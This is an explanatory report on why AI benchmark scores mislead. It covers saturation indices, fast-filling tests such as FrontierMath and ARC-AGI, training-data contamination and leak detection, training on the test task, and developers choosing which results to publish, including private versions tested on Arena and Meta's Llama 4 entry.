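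Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 rated very high. Here, saturation means that the leading models' scores are close together, whether or not they are near the maximum possible score. Because the index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, it doesn't separate benchmarks that models have nearly solved from those on which progress has stalled. LiveBench has an index value of 0.99 with top scores of about 79%, while MATH-500 has a value of 0.92 even though models have solved almost all of it. The scores come from public leaderboards, which differ in how they test models and often omit recent ones.

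### What makes a test last

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Saturation was high in 42.9% of benchmarks released in the previous two years and 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. When Akhtar and colleagues considered all the properties together, they nevertheless found that age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. They suggest that developers gradually improve their models against a fixed target until the scores converge. Popularity seemed to matter less, since citation count had no significant association with saturation after they accounted for age.

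Larger tests were less saturated, as one would expect if more questions make small differences visible. But some of this association is arithmetic, because the index is calculated partly from the number of questions. As the worked example shows, a larger test gets a lower index even when the models' scores are identical. A developer who wants to distinguish two good models should still use more questions, provided that the new ones are hard enough for at least one model to fail, since questions that both models answer correctly don't help to distinguish them.

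The most surprising claim, which Akhtar and colleagues stressed in the abstract of their February preprint, is that hiding the test questions had no protective effect against saturation. But they compared 52 public benchmarks with only eight private ones. If about half the public ones were saturated, the share among the private ones would have had to differ by roughly 37 percentage points to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a useful effect. Secrecy can stop a model from memorising answers, but a secret test will still saturate if models learn to solve the problems.

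The ICML abstract puts expert curation first, saying that it affects how well a benchmark resists saturation and that public test data does not. The numbers of public, private and saturated benchmarks are the same in both versions. Akhtar and colleagues also worded their definition of saturation more carefully. In February they wrote that no future improvement was possible on a saturated benchmark, but they now say that any further improvement would not be statistically distinguishable.

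The evidence that expert curation delays saturation is suggestive at best. Tests written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced tests of similar age, but the crowdsourced tests were older on average, and the researchers acknowledge that age may explain some of the difference. One of their examples of a durable expert-written test was also soon out of date. In February they listed ARC-AGI as unsaturated despite long exposure, but in July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which only matched the previous best result.

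Other supposed safeguards did no better. Tests with free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

### How quickly recent tests filled up

The oldest test in that study was more than nine years old. Scores on two hard, recent tests rose from near zero to near the maximum in little more than a year.

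| Test and task set | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, original 50 problems | July 2025 | Best at launch | About 5% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 v2, 43 problems | June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | About 75% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 v2, 43 problems | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 v2, 43 problems | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Spring 2025 | Best after launch | About 3% |
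| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, first version | January 2025 | o1 | 8.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 48.4% |
| HLE-Diamond, 1,000 selected questions | Late 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 80.2% |

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI helped to fund. Epoch AI, the research institute that runs it, found errors in the original problems and replaced them with a smaller set in June 2026. The first and last scores are therefore only roughly comparable, but the change can't account for a rise of more than 90 points. Much of the rise came quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* notes that an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.5, scored below 10% as recently as early 2026. *The last high wall of AI mathematics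 has fallen!*, from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra later solved the one problem that no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated.

ARC-AGI-2 consists of grid puzzles in which a model has to infer a rule from a few examples. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July, which only matched the previous best. The newest model no longer stood out, although its score was still almost ten points below the maximum.

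Humanity's Last Exam has lasted longer. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains that the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the exam because models were scoring over 90% on tests such as MMLU. Experts from 50 countries submitted questions, and the organisers rejected any that the models of the time could answer. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), about 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempted submissions passed this filter, and the final exam has 2,500 questions. The very low starting score was therefore partly a result of the filter. Models could probably have answered some of the questions they failed during selection if they had tried again.

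The test's makers thought it plausible that a model would pass 50% by the end of 2025, but progress this time was slightly slower. The best score was still 48.4% in mid-February 2026, compared with about 90% for human experts in their own fields.

In September 2026 the two organisations released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of the exam. The best model listed by late 2026 scored 80.2%, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon with 71.3%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of a difference at these scores is about two points. The test therefore clearly separates the leader from the other two models but can't distinguish between those two. Scores on the subset are also a poor measure of progress since February, because the questions are different. The full exam contains disputed answers, especially in chemistry and biology, so nobody knows exactly what score a model would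 get on it by answering every question correctly.

It isn't clear why this exam lasted longer than the other two. Part of the reason may be that its questions cover more than 100 subjects, many of them obscure, whereas developers can easily generate practice material for mathematics and puzzles because a program can check the answers. This can't be the whole reason, because about two fifths of the exam is also mathematics.

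### A ceiling that looks like a plateau

A developer that sees its models' scores level off may conclude that larger models have stopped getting better. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute halves the share of questions a model gets wrong, and that the answer key is wrong on 4% of all the questions. A model that gives the true answer to one of those 4% is marked wrong. The table uses invented numbers.

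| Training compute | Questions truly answered correctly | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 90% | 86.4% |
| 10× | 95% | 91.2% |
| 100× | 97.5% | 93.6% |
| 1,000× | 98.75% | 94.8% |

The true error rate halves each time. The measured error rate falls by 35%, then 27%, then 19%, because the score can't rise above 96%. A team that assumed a maximum of 100% would think the gains from scaling were shrinking, and it might cancel a larger run that was worth the money. The forecasting curves in the previous section have the same weakness. Their formula includes a highest possible score, and if the team sets that too high, it will attribute the flattening to the models.

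Anthropic's Opus 5 shows how much the choice of test matters. In July 2026, it did no better than the best earlier models on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but it scored 30.2% on their interactive successor, ARC-AGI-3, where Anthropic's Fable models had reached around 20% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. Six weeks later, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported a score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness.

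The older ARC tests had too little room to show a large gain, but ARC-AGI-3 may have exaggerated Opus 5's improvement. Anthropic developed the model after the test's format became public, so the company could have trained it on similar puzzles, though nobody has shown that it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 tied statistically with Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, and it improved on its predecessor by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 did well on a game with common mechanics but worse than its predecessor on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. A developer deciding whether to repeat Anthropic's approach at a larger scale would want results from several new tests.

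Some tasks may also have a real limit below 100%. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, calculates the highest possible reliability on a task as

R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output before anyone reads the prompt, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. (R* is unrelated to the R in the saturation index.) An arithmetic problem completely determines its answer, so its R* is 1. A request for a moving poem doesn't specify what the reader finds moving, so its R* is lower, and training can't supply the missing information. Extra context can help if the information exists somewhere, such as in a company's files, but not if the right answer is a matter of taste.

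To look for such limits, Majumdar applied the saturation index to different types of task. The highly saturated mathematics tests all had near-perfect top scores. Most writing tests had top scores well below the maximum, and all but one of those were highly saturated. This fits the theory, but inconsistent judges or a faulty answer key would produce the same pattern. One of Majumdar's examples of an ambiguous test is Natural Questions, which Wei dropped because of its answer key. A temporary lack of progress would also look the same, at least until a better model appeared.

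A team can often tell that a test has reached its ceiling by reading the questions its best models still get wrong. If several independently trained models give the same answer and it differs from the answer key, the key is probably wrong. If the models fail on different questions, or fail only sometimes, a better model could probably still score higher. The team can also run the same models on a harder test. If scores there keep rising with compute, the levelling off came from the first test. This check requires harder tasks, and safety teams that measure the length of tasks a model can complete are running out of long ones.

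A benchmark that is saturated for the best models may still be useful for smaller ones. MMLU can no longer rank the leading models, but small models score far below its ceiling, and Magnusson and colleagues found it to be one of the tests that needed the least compute for choosing training data. A developer might sensibly use MMLU to compare proxy experiments but ignore it when comparing finished models.

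### Luck that looks like a lead

A ranking still has a winner when the test can't separate the models. Suppose five models are equally good and each has a 92% chance of answering any question correctly. On 500 questions, if their errors are independent, the winner will lead the runner-up by about 0.8 points on average and the last model by about 2.8. If developers release the models one after another, the second has a one in two chance of setting a record, and the chance falls to one in five for the fifth. These records could be reported as steady progress even though the newer models are no better than the first.

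This also affects a team that trains five versions of a model and keeps the highest scorer. If the versions are equally good, the winner's score will overstate its ability by about 1.4 points on average. The team may attribute the higher score to whatever was different about that version and build the change into its next large run. Testing the winner again on new questions would reveal the mistake, because the extra points would tend to disappear.

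When models score about the same on a test, choosing the wrong one matters only if it costs more to train or run, or if the models differ in something the buyer needs that the test doesn't measure. ARC Prize noted that Opus 5 matched the previous best scores on the two older ARC tests at slightly higher cost. Because the scores are so close, price is a better basis than score for choosing between Opus 5 and the earlier leaders.

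Even a large gap between models can be uncertain when the test is small. The Decoder ran a headline about Claude Fable 5's 13-point lead over GPT-5.5 on FrontierMath Tier 4, but the test has only 43 problems, so the lead amounts to five or six of them. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is about eight points, which makes the lead only 1.6 standard errors. Comparing the models problem by problem could give a more precise estimate, and Fable 5 may well be better at research mathematics. But even before Tier 4 was saturated, its scores were too imprecise to distinguish a true lead of three points from one of 20.

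Scale AI's rankings for Humanity's Last Exam take such uncertainty into account. Each model's rank is one plus the number of models that are significantly better, so statistically tied models can share a place. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) counts a model as better only if the bottom of its 95% interval is above the top of the other's. This rule is stricter than a direct test of the difference and will sometimes report a tie between models that do differ. For most buyers, missing a real difference does less harm than paying extra for a lead that doesn't exist.

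### Is saturation just success?

One could reply that saturation is a sign of success. If a benchmark measures an ability properly and all the leading models solve it, they have acquired that ability, and researchers can move on to something harder. Akhtar and colleagues largely agree: they treat saturation as neutral and consider it a problem only when the models have not mastered the task.

This is right about tests that cover everything a user needs. If a company wants a model to add up invoices and several models always do so correctly, it should take the cheapest. But the same result doesn't help a developer choose which model design to scale up, because the better design scores no higher than the others.

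A high score can also hide failures that matter. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. It grouped the prompts into families of four, each built from one original prompt. The top five models answered 96 to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but the same five scored between 80.5 and 92.4% when they had to be right consistently across a family.

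Much of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The stricter score doesn't necessarily reveal a new weakness or rank the models more reliably, since it magnifies chance differences along with real ones. It does show how the remaining errors add up for someone who relies on a model repeatedly. A model with a 2% error rate makes half as many mistakes as one with 4%, although both look close to perfect on a leaderboard. Kelly and colleagues also found that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so a company that wanted a model to read forms would have more reason to worry than the average score suggests.

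The reply is weakest when a test covers less than its name implies. Scale AI says that a high score on Humanity's Last Exam would show expert-level performance on closed academic questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own. Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation most dangerous on benchmarks with known validity problems, because people may believe that the models have mastered a skill the test never properly measured. They think governments that write a fixed list of benchmarks into their rules are especially at risk, because they often can't update the list as fast as the tests become outdated.

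Calling saturation a success also assumes that the models worked out the answers. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, which follows models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over several years, attributes saturation partly to better models and partly to training data that likely included many of the test sets. Either could produce a score of 98% on published questions.

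## When models have seen the test or trained for it

Developers can raise a benchmark score in at least four ways that improve the model's wider ability much less, or not at all. The simplest is exact leakage. Training text comes largely from the web, where many benchmarks appear, so a model may learn the questions and answers, as happened with some problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

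A leaked question may also reach the training data as a paraphrase or translation. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, cite a 2023 experiment in which training on rephrased test questions raised a 13-billion-parameter model's scores to GPT-4's level. A search for the original wording would not have found those questions.

Developers can also train a model on the kind of task a test uses without using any of the test's questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) lists several models whose makers did this from late 2023. The developers of Qwen and Olmo 1.7 added examples of instructions and responses to their pretraining data, and the makers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining text to look more like question answering.

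Finally, a developer can try several mixtures of training data and keep the one with the best benchmark results. Google did this for its Gemma models, and Meta did it for Llama 3. The Olmo 3 team picked its mixture by predicted loss on benchmark answers.

### How choosing data trains for the test

Suppose a team tests 25 data mixtures on one benchmark, and each mixture affects the score by changing the model's general ability and its familiarity with the benchmark's subjects and style. If these two effects are independent and each has a standard deviation of one point, the top mixture will score about 2.8 points above the average one, but only half of that gain will come from general ability.

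The benchmark has become a training target, even though no test question has entered the training data. The team used the benchmark scores to choose that data, and every comparison favors text that resembles the test. If the team repeats this at several stages of training, the extra points can add up.

New questions of the same kind would not expose the problem, because the model really has become better at them. The team would have to try a benchmark with a different format or subject. Such selection may be one reason Olmo 3's lead over Marin was much smaller on the held-out mathematics test than on the tests used to guide its development.

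### Searching for copies

A developer with access to the training data can search it for runs of words that also appear in a benchmark. To catch paraphrases, the developer can also search for passages with a similar meaning. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of this kind that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test tasks from 12 groups of benchmarks.

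If a search finds matches, the developer can remove those questions from the test and recalculate the score. According to *IronLLM* (2026), a report on a family of small models, this changed most scores by no more than 2.5 points. The report treats the effect as limited, but 2.5 points is more than the gap between the five leading models on many saturated benchmarks. The recalculated score also still includes any matching questions that the search missed.

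Even a perfect search of the training data for test questions would miss the material the questions were written from. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private clinical genetics test written from published case reports. Many models have probably been trained on those reports, although none has been trained on the questions.

Outsiders usually can't search the training data, so they look for signs of memorization in a model's output. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could fill in missing parts of test questions. All three succeeded far more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated ones. Some correct guesses may have come from patterns in the questions rather than memorization, and the paper suggests this also happened on the new benchmarks.

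Qin, Xie and colleagues found more direct evidence in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026). They studied base models, which have finished pretraining but have not yet learned to follow instructions. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers. On HumanEval, the set of short programming problems, two models even reproduced a spelling mistake.

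Qin and colleagues counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any answer options and the reference answer. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
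| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, but it may not be the weakest of the four, because the adjusted score assumes that it could not have solved any of the leaked questions by itself. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, its score drops from 91.2% to 17.2%, yet those figures imply that it solved about 86% of the questions it did not reproduce, compared with 92% of those it did. Either it had memorised more than it wrote out, or it could have solved many of the leaked questions anyway. The adjusted average is best read as a lower bound. A team choosing between these models would need to test them on new questions.

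The method can also flag a test the model hasn't seen, or miss one it has. All four models reproduced 13 to 14% of WinoGrande, probably because its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model shown one can write the other without having seen the test. And a model that reproduces nothing may still have seen the test.

Hidden tests can also leak during later training. Qin and colleagues repeated an experiment by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model carries out tasks on a computer and hidden tests check the result. They looked for cases where the model stated a rule found only in the hidden tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro did this on 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor Kimi K3 did it on one. In a task that called for a Bach-style harmony, K3.1 Pro was asked for its instructions and listed the four vocal ranges used by the hidden test.

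Some of these cases may be false alarms, because a model might guess such ranges from music textbooks and an automatic judge did the counting. Schaeffer and Räuker also found that when they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, the model kept following the old rule, which is harder to explain without a leak.

### Writing the same test again

Another way to detect contamination is to write new questions as similar as possible to the old ones. A model that has memorised the old answers should do worse on the new test. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* and called the new test GSM1k.

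Human writers each saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a given number of steps to solve. A second person solved it without seeing the answer, and the team discarded the problem if the answers differed. After further checks, the team selected problems to match the size of GSM8K's answers, which left 1,205 of 2,108 problems.

The comparison works only if the two tests are equally hard. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new test was probably no harder. When shown four old problems and a new one, they identified the new one 22% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing.

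In the latest version of the study, accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new GSM1k problems. NLP News' *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation* quotes an earlier figure of 10% for models from the Phi and Mistral families. Almost all of these models did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did about as well on both. The models with the largest drops could still reason. Phi-2's accuracy, for example, fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

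A model whose score does not drop on new problems may still have seen the test questions in training. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of overfitting, and the company is unlikely to have kept the questions out of the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve new problems even if it has seen the test questions.

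Memorisation also explained only part of the drops. Models that gave the GSM8K questions a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36, and one of the models with the largest drops gave the questions a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have trained on similar problems, or kept whichever checkpoint scored best on GSM8K. Choosing a checkpoint this way can fit a model to the particular questions in a test even if it never trains on them.

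A parallel test is less useful for detecting practice on similar problems, because a model with enough practice will do well on both versions. Another approach is to change the tasks themselves, as MaxxBench does by altering the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark, DeepSWE. When Qin and colleagues ran both sets in 2026, scores were lower on the altered tasks, falling from 75.8% to 62.5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and from 83.8% to 68.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The models may have learned the familiar tasks too narrowly. But the altered tasks may be harder, and without a check like the timed human trials for GSM1k, the drops aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

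### Questions newer than the model

Testers can avoid leakage from training data by using questions published after that data was collected. NLP News notes that GPT models do much better on programming problems published before their training cutoff than on later ones. The later problems could be harder, so this comparison is more convincing if models with later cutoffs don't show the same drop at that date.

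Such tests also become less reliable over time. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) uses questions that their author kept private until publishing them in late 2025. It warns that a test may become partly contaminated within months, and compares models with different training dates to look for this. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) proposes comparing scores across benchmarks to see whether scores on one have shifted since its release. A shift can't prove contamination, because developers could also have made real progress in that subject.

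The date of the question matters less than the date of the information needed to answer it. Angulo and colleagues describe a test in which a model must use older evidence to predict which gene causes a disease. If the model's training data includes the discovery of that gene's role, the model can recall the answer even if the question is new.

A model with internet access may also find the answers during the test, and programming tasks can contain them, for instance in a project's version history. Angulo and colleagues therefore recommend checking the record of each run. A secret test can still have most of these problems, since in their view secrecy only keeps the questions themselves from leaking.

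### The same practice for every model

Instead of trying to detect how much each model has practised, testers can give all of them the same practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried this on 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers' reports began to describe pretraining on test-like tasks. They then fitted

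A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, r is the score from guessing, and c is the point on the log scale at which models begin to do better than guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same compute. This advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then trained every model on the same extra material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, θ was about half a point on each test and not statistically significant. Older models had improved a great deal, often from the level of guessing, while newer ones had gained little.

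The question format helps to explain the MMLU result. Newer models led by about 7 points when they had to choose a letter. The lead shrank to under one point, which was not significant, when researchers compared the probabilities of the answer texts instead. Newer models also had no significant lead on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag in their usual answer-text format, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the researchers rewrote these tests as lettered multiple-choice questions. If newer models had merely memorised MMLU, rewriting two other tests should not have given them a similar lead.

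So the newer models had mostly become better at multiple-choice questions, without necessarily knowing more. By one measure, the improvement since November 2023 shrank to about a sixth of its apparent size after the extra training. An investor who relied on unadjusted scores would have greatly overestimated how much more efficiently developers were using compute.

Training for the test also changed the scale at which an ability seemed to emerge. Older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² operations. After training on 64,000 examples, they began to do so at about 5.6 × 10²⁰, or 23 times less compute. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute then explained 95% of the variation, up from 63%. Using the Brier score instead of accuracy had not removed the jump. Small models may therefore already have some of the abilities that seem to appear suddenly in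 larger ones, but be unable to show them in the format of the test.

A poor result from a small trial model may therefore reflect a lack of training on the task more than a weak design. Giving every trial model the same task training could make forecasts more reliable, but those forecasts would apply to models specialised for the task.

### When the better model loses

In this hypothetical example, a company wants to buy a base model and adapt it to its own work. It tests two candidates on 1,000 questions, each with four lettered options. Model A knows more of the answers, but model B has practised choosing letters. When a model can't match what it knows to a letter, it guesses.

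| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers known | 700 | 600 |
| Share of known answers matched to the right letter | 60% | 95% |
| Score as released | 56.5% | 67.8% |
| Share matched after the same practice | 95% | 95% |
| Score after the same practice | 74.9% | 67.8% |

As released, A matches 420 of the answers it knows to the right letter and guesses on the other 580 questions, which gives it another 145. B matches 570 and gains about 108 by guessing. The company would choose B by a margin of 11 points, although A would be seven points better after the same practice. The company would probably never notice the mistake unless it also adapted A.

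In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Guanhua Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) examined how much such differences in preparation affect real rankings. They used 24 benchmarks and 61 models from six families, each with at most 14 billion parameters. Before testing a model on a benchmark, they trained it on that benchmark's training questions, which do not appear in the test. This produced 1,464 adapted models.

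They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 for the models as released to 0.76 after training. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on about 76% of model pairs before training and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The first version of the study, from July 2025, reported a similar rise, from 0.51 to 0.74.

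Agreement rose even between tests of apparently the same skill. The τ between the two mathematics benchmarks was only 0.55 before training and 0.84 after it. A company that chose a model by its score on one benchmark before training would have had a fairly poor guide to its score on the other.

Much of the remaining agreement probably comes from size, since the models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters and large ones usually beat small ones. The rankings after training also followed pretraining compute closely. But the models were the same size before and after training, so size can't explain the increase in agreement. It is less clear whether training helps as much when a buyer compares two models of similar size and quality. The researchers also left out six benchmarks on which training had gone wrong, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models.

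### Is preparation an ability?

One could object that a well-prepared model really is better. A model trained to solve school mathematics problems can solve them, and a tester who gives every other model the same training removes a real advantage. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider such training acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave runners an advantage and which the organisers did not ban.

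The objection is right for someone who will use a model as released. A tutoring company that needs a model to answer school mathematics problems should choose the one that does, however it learned to. Giving models equal practice before testing them can also hide gains that matter to customers. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 performs about as well as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and took similar compute to pretrain, but it is much cheaper to run.

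But a model's preparation for a test benefits customers only if it carries over to their own work. Practice at picking lettered answers doesn't help a lawyer who asks open questions, and a memorised answer is useful only if the same question comes up again. Customers can check this by testing models on examples of their own tasks.

The objection is much weaker when someone plans to train the model further, because that training will supply much of the missing preparation. This is true for companies that adapt base models and for developers choosing a design or data mixture to scale up, who will later teach the large model to follow instructions and answer questions. If these developers compare trial models without preparing them first, they may spend the budget on a design that needed less practice but would end up worse.

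Developers may not need to adapt every trial model to avoid this. Guanhua Zhang and colleagues measured how well base models predicted text written in 2025, after all the models were released. The models' rankings on this measure before any extra training agreed well with their rankings on the 24 benchmarks after training, with an average τ of 0.78. For models that had already learned to follow instructions, the average was only 0.51, so the shortcut works best early in development.

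If a developer plans to release a model's weights, a safety team also needs to know what the model could do after more training, since anyone who downloads the weights can train it further. When models are available only through a company's servers, outsiders often can't compare them after further training, because some providers don't easily allow customers to train them.

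## When developers choose which results to show

Practice and leaked questions change what a model can do on a test. A developer can also get a misleading score without changing the model, by measuring it several times and publishing the best result. Even if every measurement is sound, the published score will be too high on average.

### The best of many tries

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model that are equally good, and chance moves each version's measured rating with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest result exceeds the true rating by

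bias = σ × e(n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the measurements and e(n) is the expected value of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Versions tested | e(n) | Average exaggeration if σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points |

The first few tries bring most of the benefit. If a rival has a model that is truly 10 points better but tests it only once, the best of the ten weaker versions will still beat it by five points on average. Readers can't detect this from the usual standard error, which is calculated as if the developer had tested only one version.

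If the versions differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurement noise is the same as before. The best of ten will then appear about 34 points above the average version, and about 28 of those points will be real. The winner's score overstates its true rating by about seven points instead of 15, and the developer has also found a better model to release.

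### Private trials on Arena

On the website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, people enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength π_i and assumes that

probability that i beats j = π_i/(π_i + π_j)

On Arena's scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes, and a 100-point lead about 64%.

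In 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that a few developers had tested many unreleased versions of their models on Arena under anonymous labels, then released the one they preferred. It counted 27 such versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March of that year, and none from academic laboratories. Meta then released one model, which took second place on the leaderboard.

The researchers also tried the practice themselves, submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling Arena that the copies were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct but doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who picks the higher score benefits from this noise. With 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena now requires, the standard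 error of a rating is about 11 points if one ignores ties, so the 10 points in the example above are realistic for a newly tested model.

The two sides disagreed most about the size of the advantage. The study reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated ratings arbitrarily, and estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives a figure close to Arena's. With 3,000 votes the standard error is about six points, so the best of 50 equally good versions would gain about 14. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions would require a spread of about 27 points. Voting noise produces far less than that, so most of the spread would have to come from real differences between the versions.

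Arena also said the bias disappears as new votes arrive. If Arena pools old and new votes, a 20-point exaggeration falls to 10 points once the released model has received as many new votes as it had before release, and to 5 once it has received three times as many. But a model gets the most attention from journalists and customers in its first days, when the exaggeration is largest.

New votes can't remove the advantage that some developers get from having more Arena data. Arena shares conversations with developers whose models it tests, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while the developers of 83 open-weight models had together received 29.7%. Arena also showed some companies' models far more often than others'. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest figure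 for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Old prompts help developers prepare models for new ones because users repeat themselves, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

To estimate how much Arena data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with different shares of it. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with another model as the judge. The copy trained without Arena data beat Llama 3.1 8B on 23.5% of prompts. The copy with 30% Arena data won on 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won on 49.9%, a relative gain of 112% over the copy with none. MMLU scores did not improve. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has a fixed set of questions and no human voters, so the 112% does not measure a gain on Arena itself. The experiment shows that such data can improve results on Arena-like prompts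 without a similar gain in general knowledge.

Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could submit several versions if there was capacity, and that in 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, the company whose models the researchers used. Smaller developers may not have known that they could submit several versions. Arena had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, but it promised to state explicitly that this option was open to everyone.

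The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still let developers try several versions privately and withdraw an unreleased model from testing. But Arena now marks the score of any model it tested anonymously as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. Once it begins testing a public model, it publishes the result whatever the score. These rules deal fairly well with lucky scores, but not with the advantage of having more data.

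### Llama 4 on Arena

New votes correct a lucky score only if people are voting on the same model. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, advertised a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model, which was different from the version people could download.

Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. Meta replied that it experimented with many versions. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put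 the word "Experimental" in the name, though readers had to know that this meant a different model from the one available for download.

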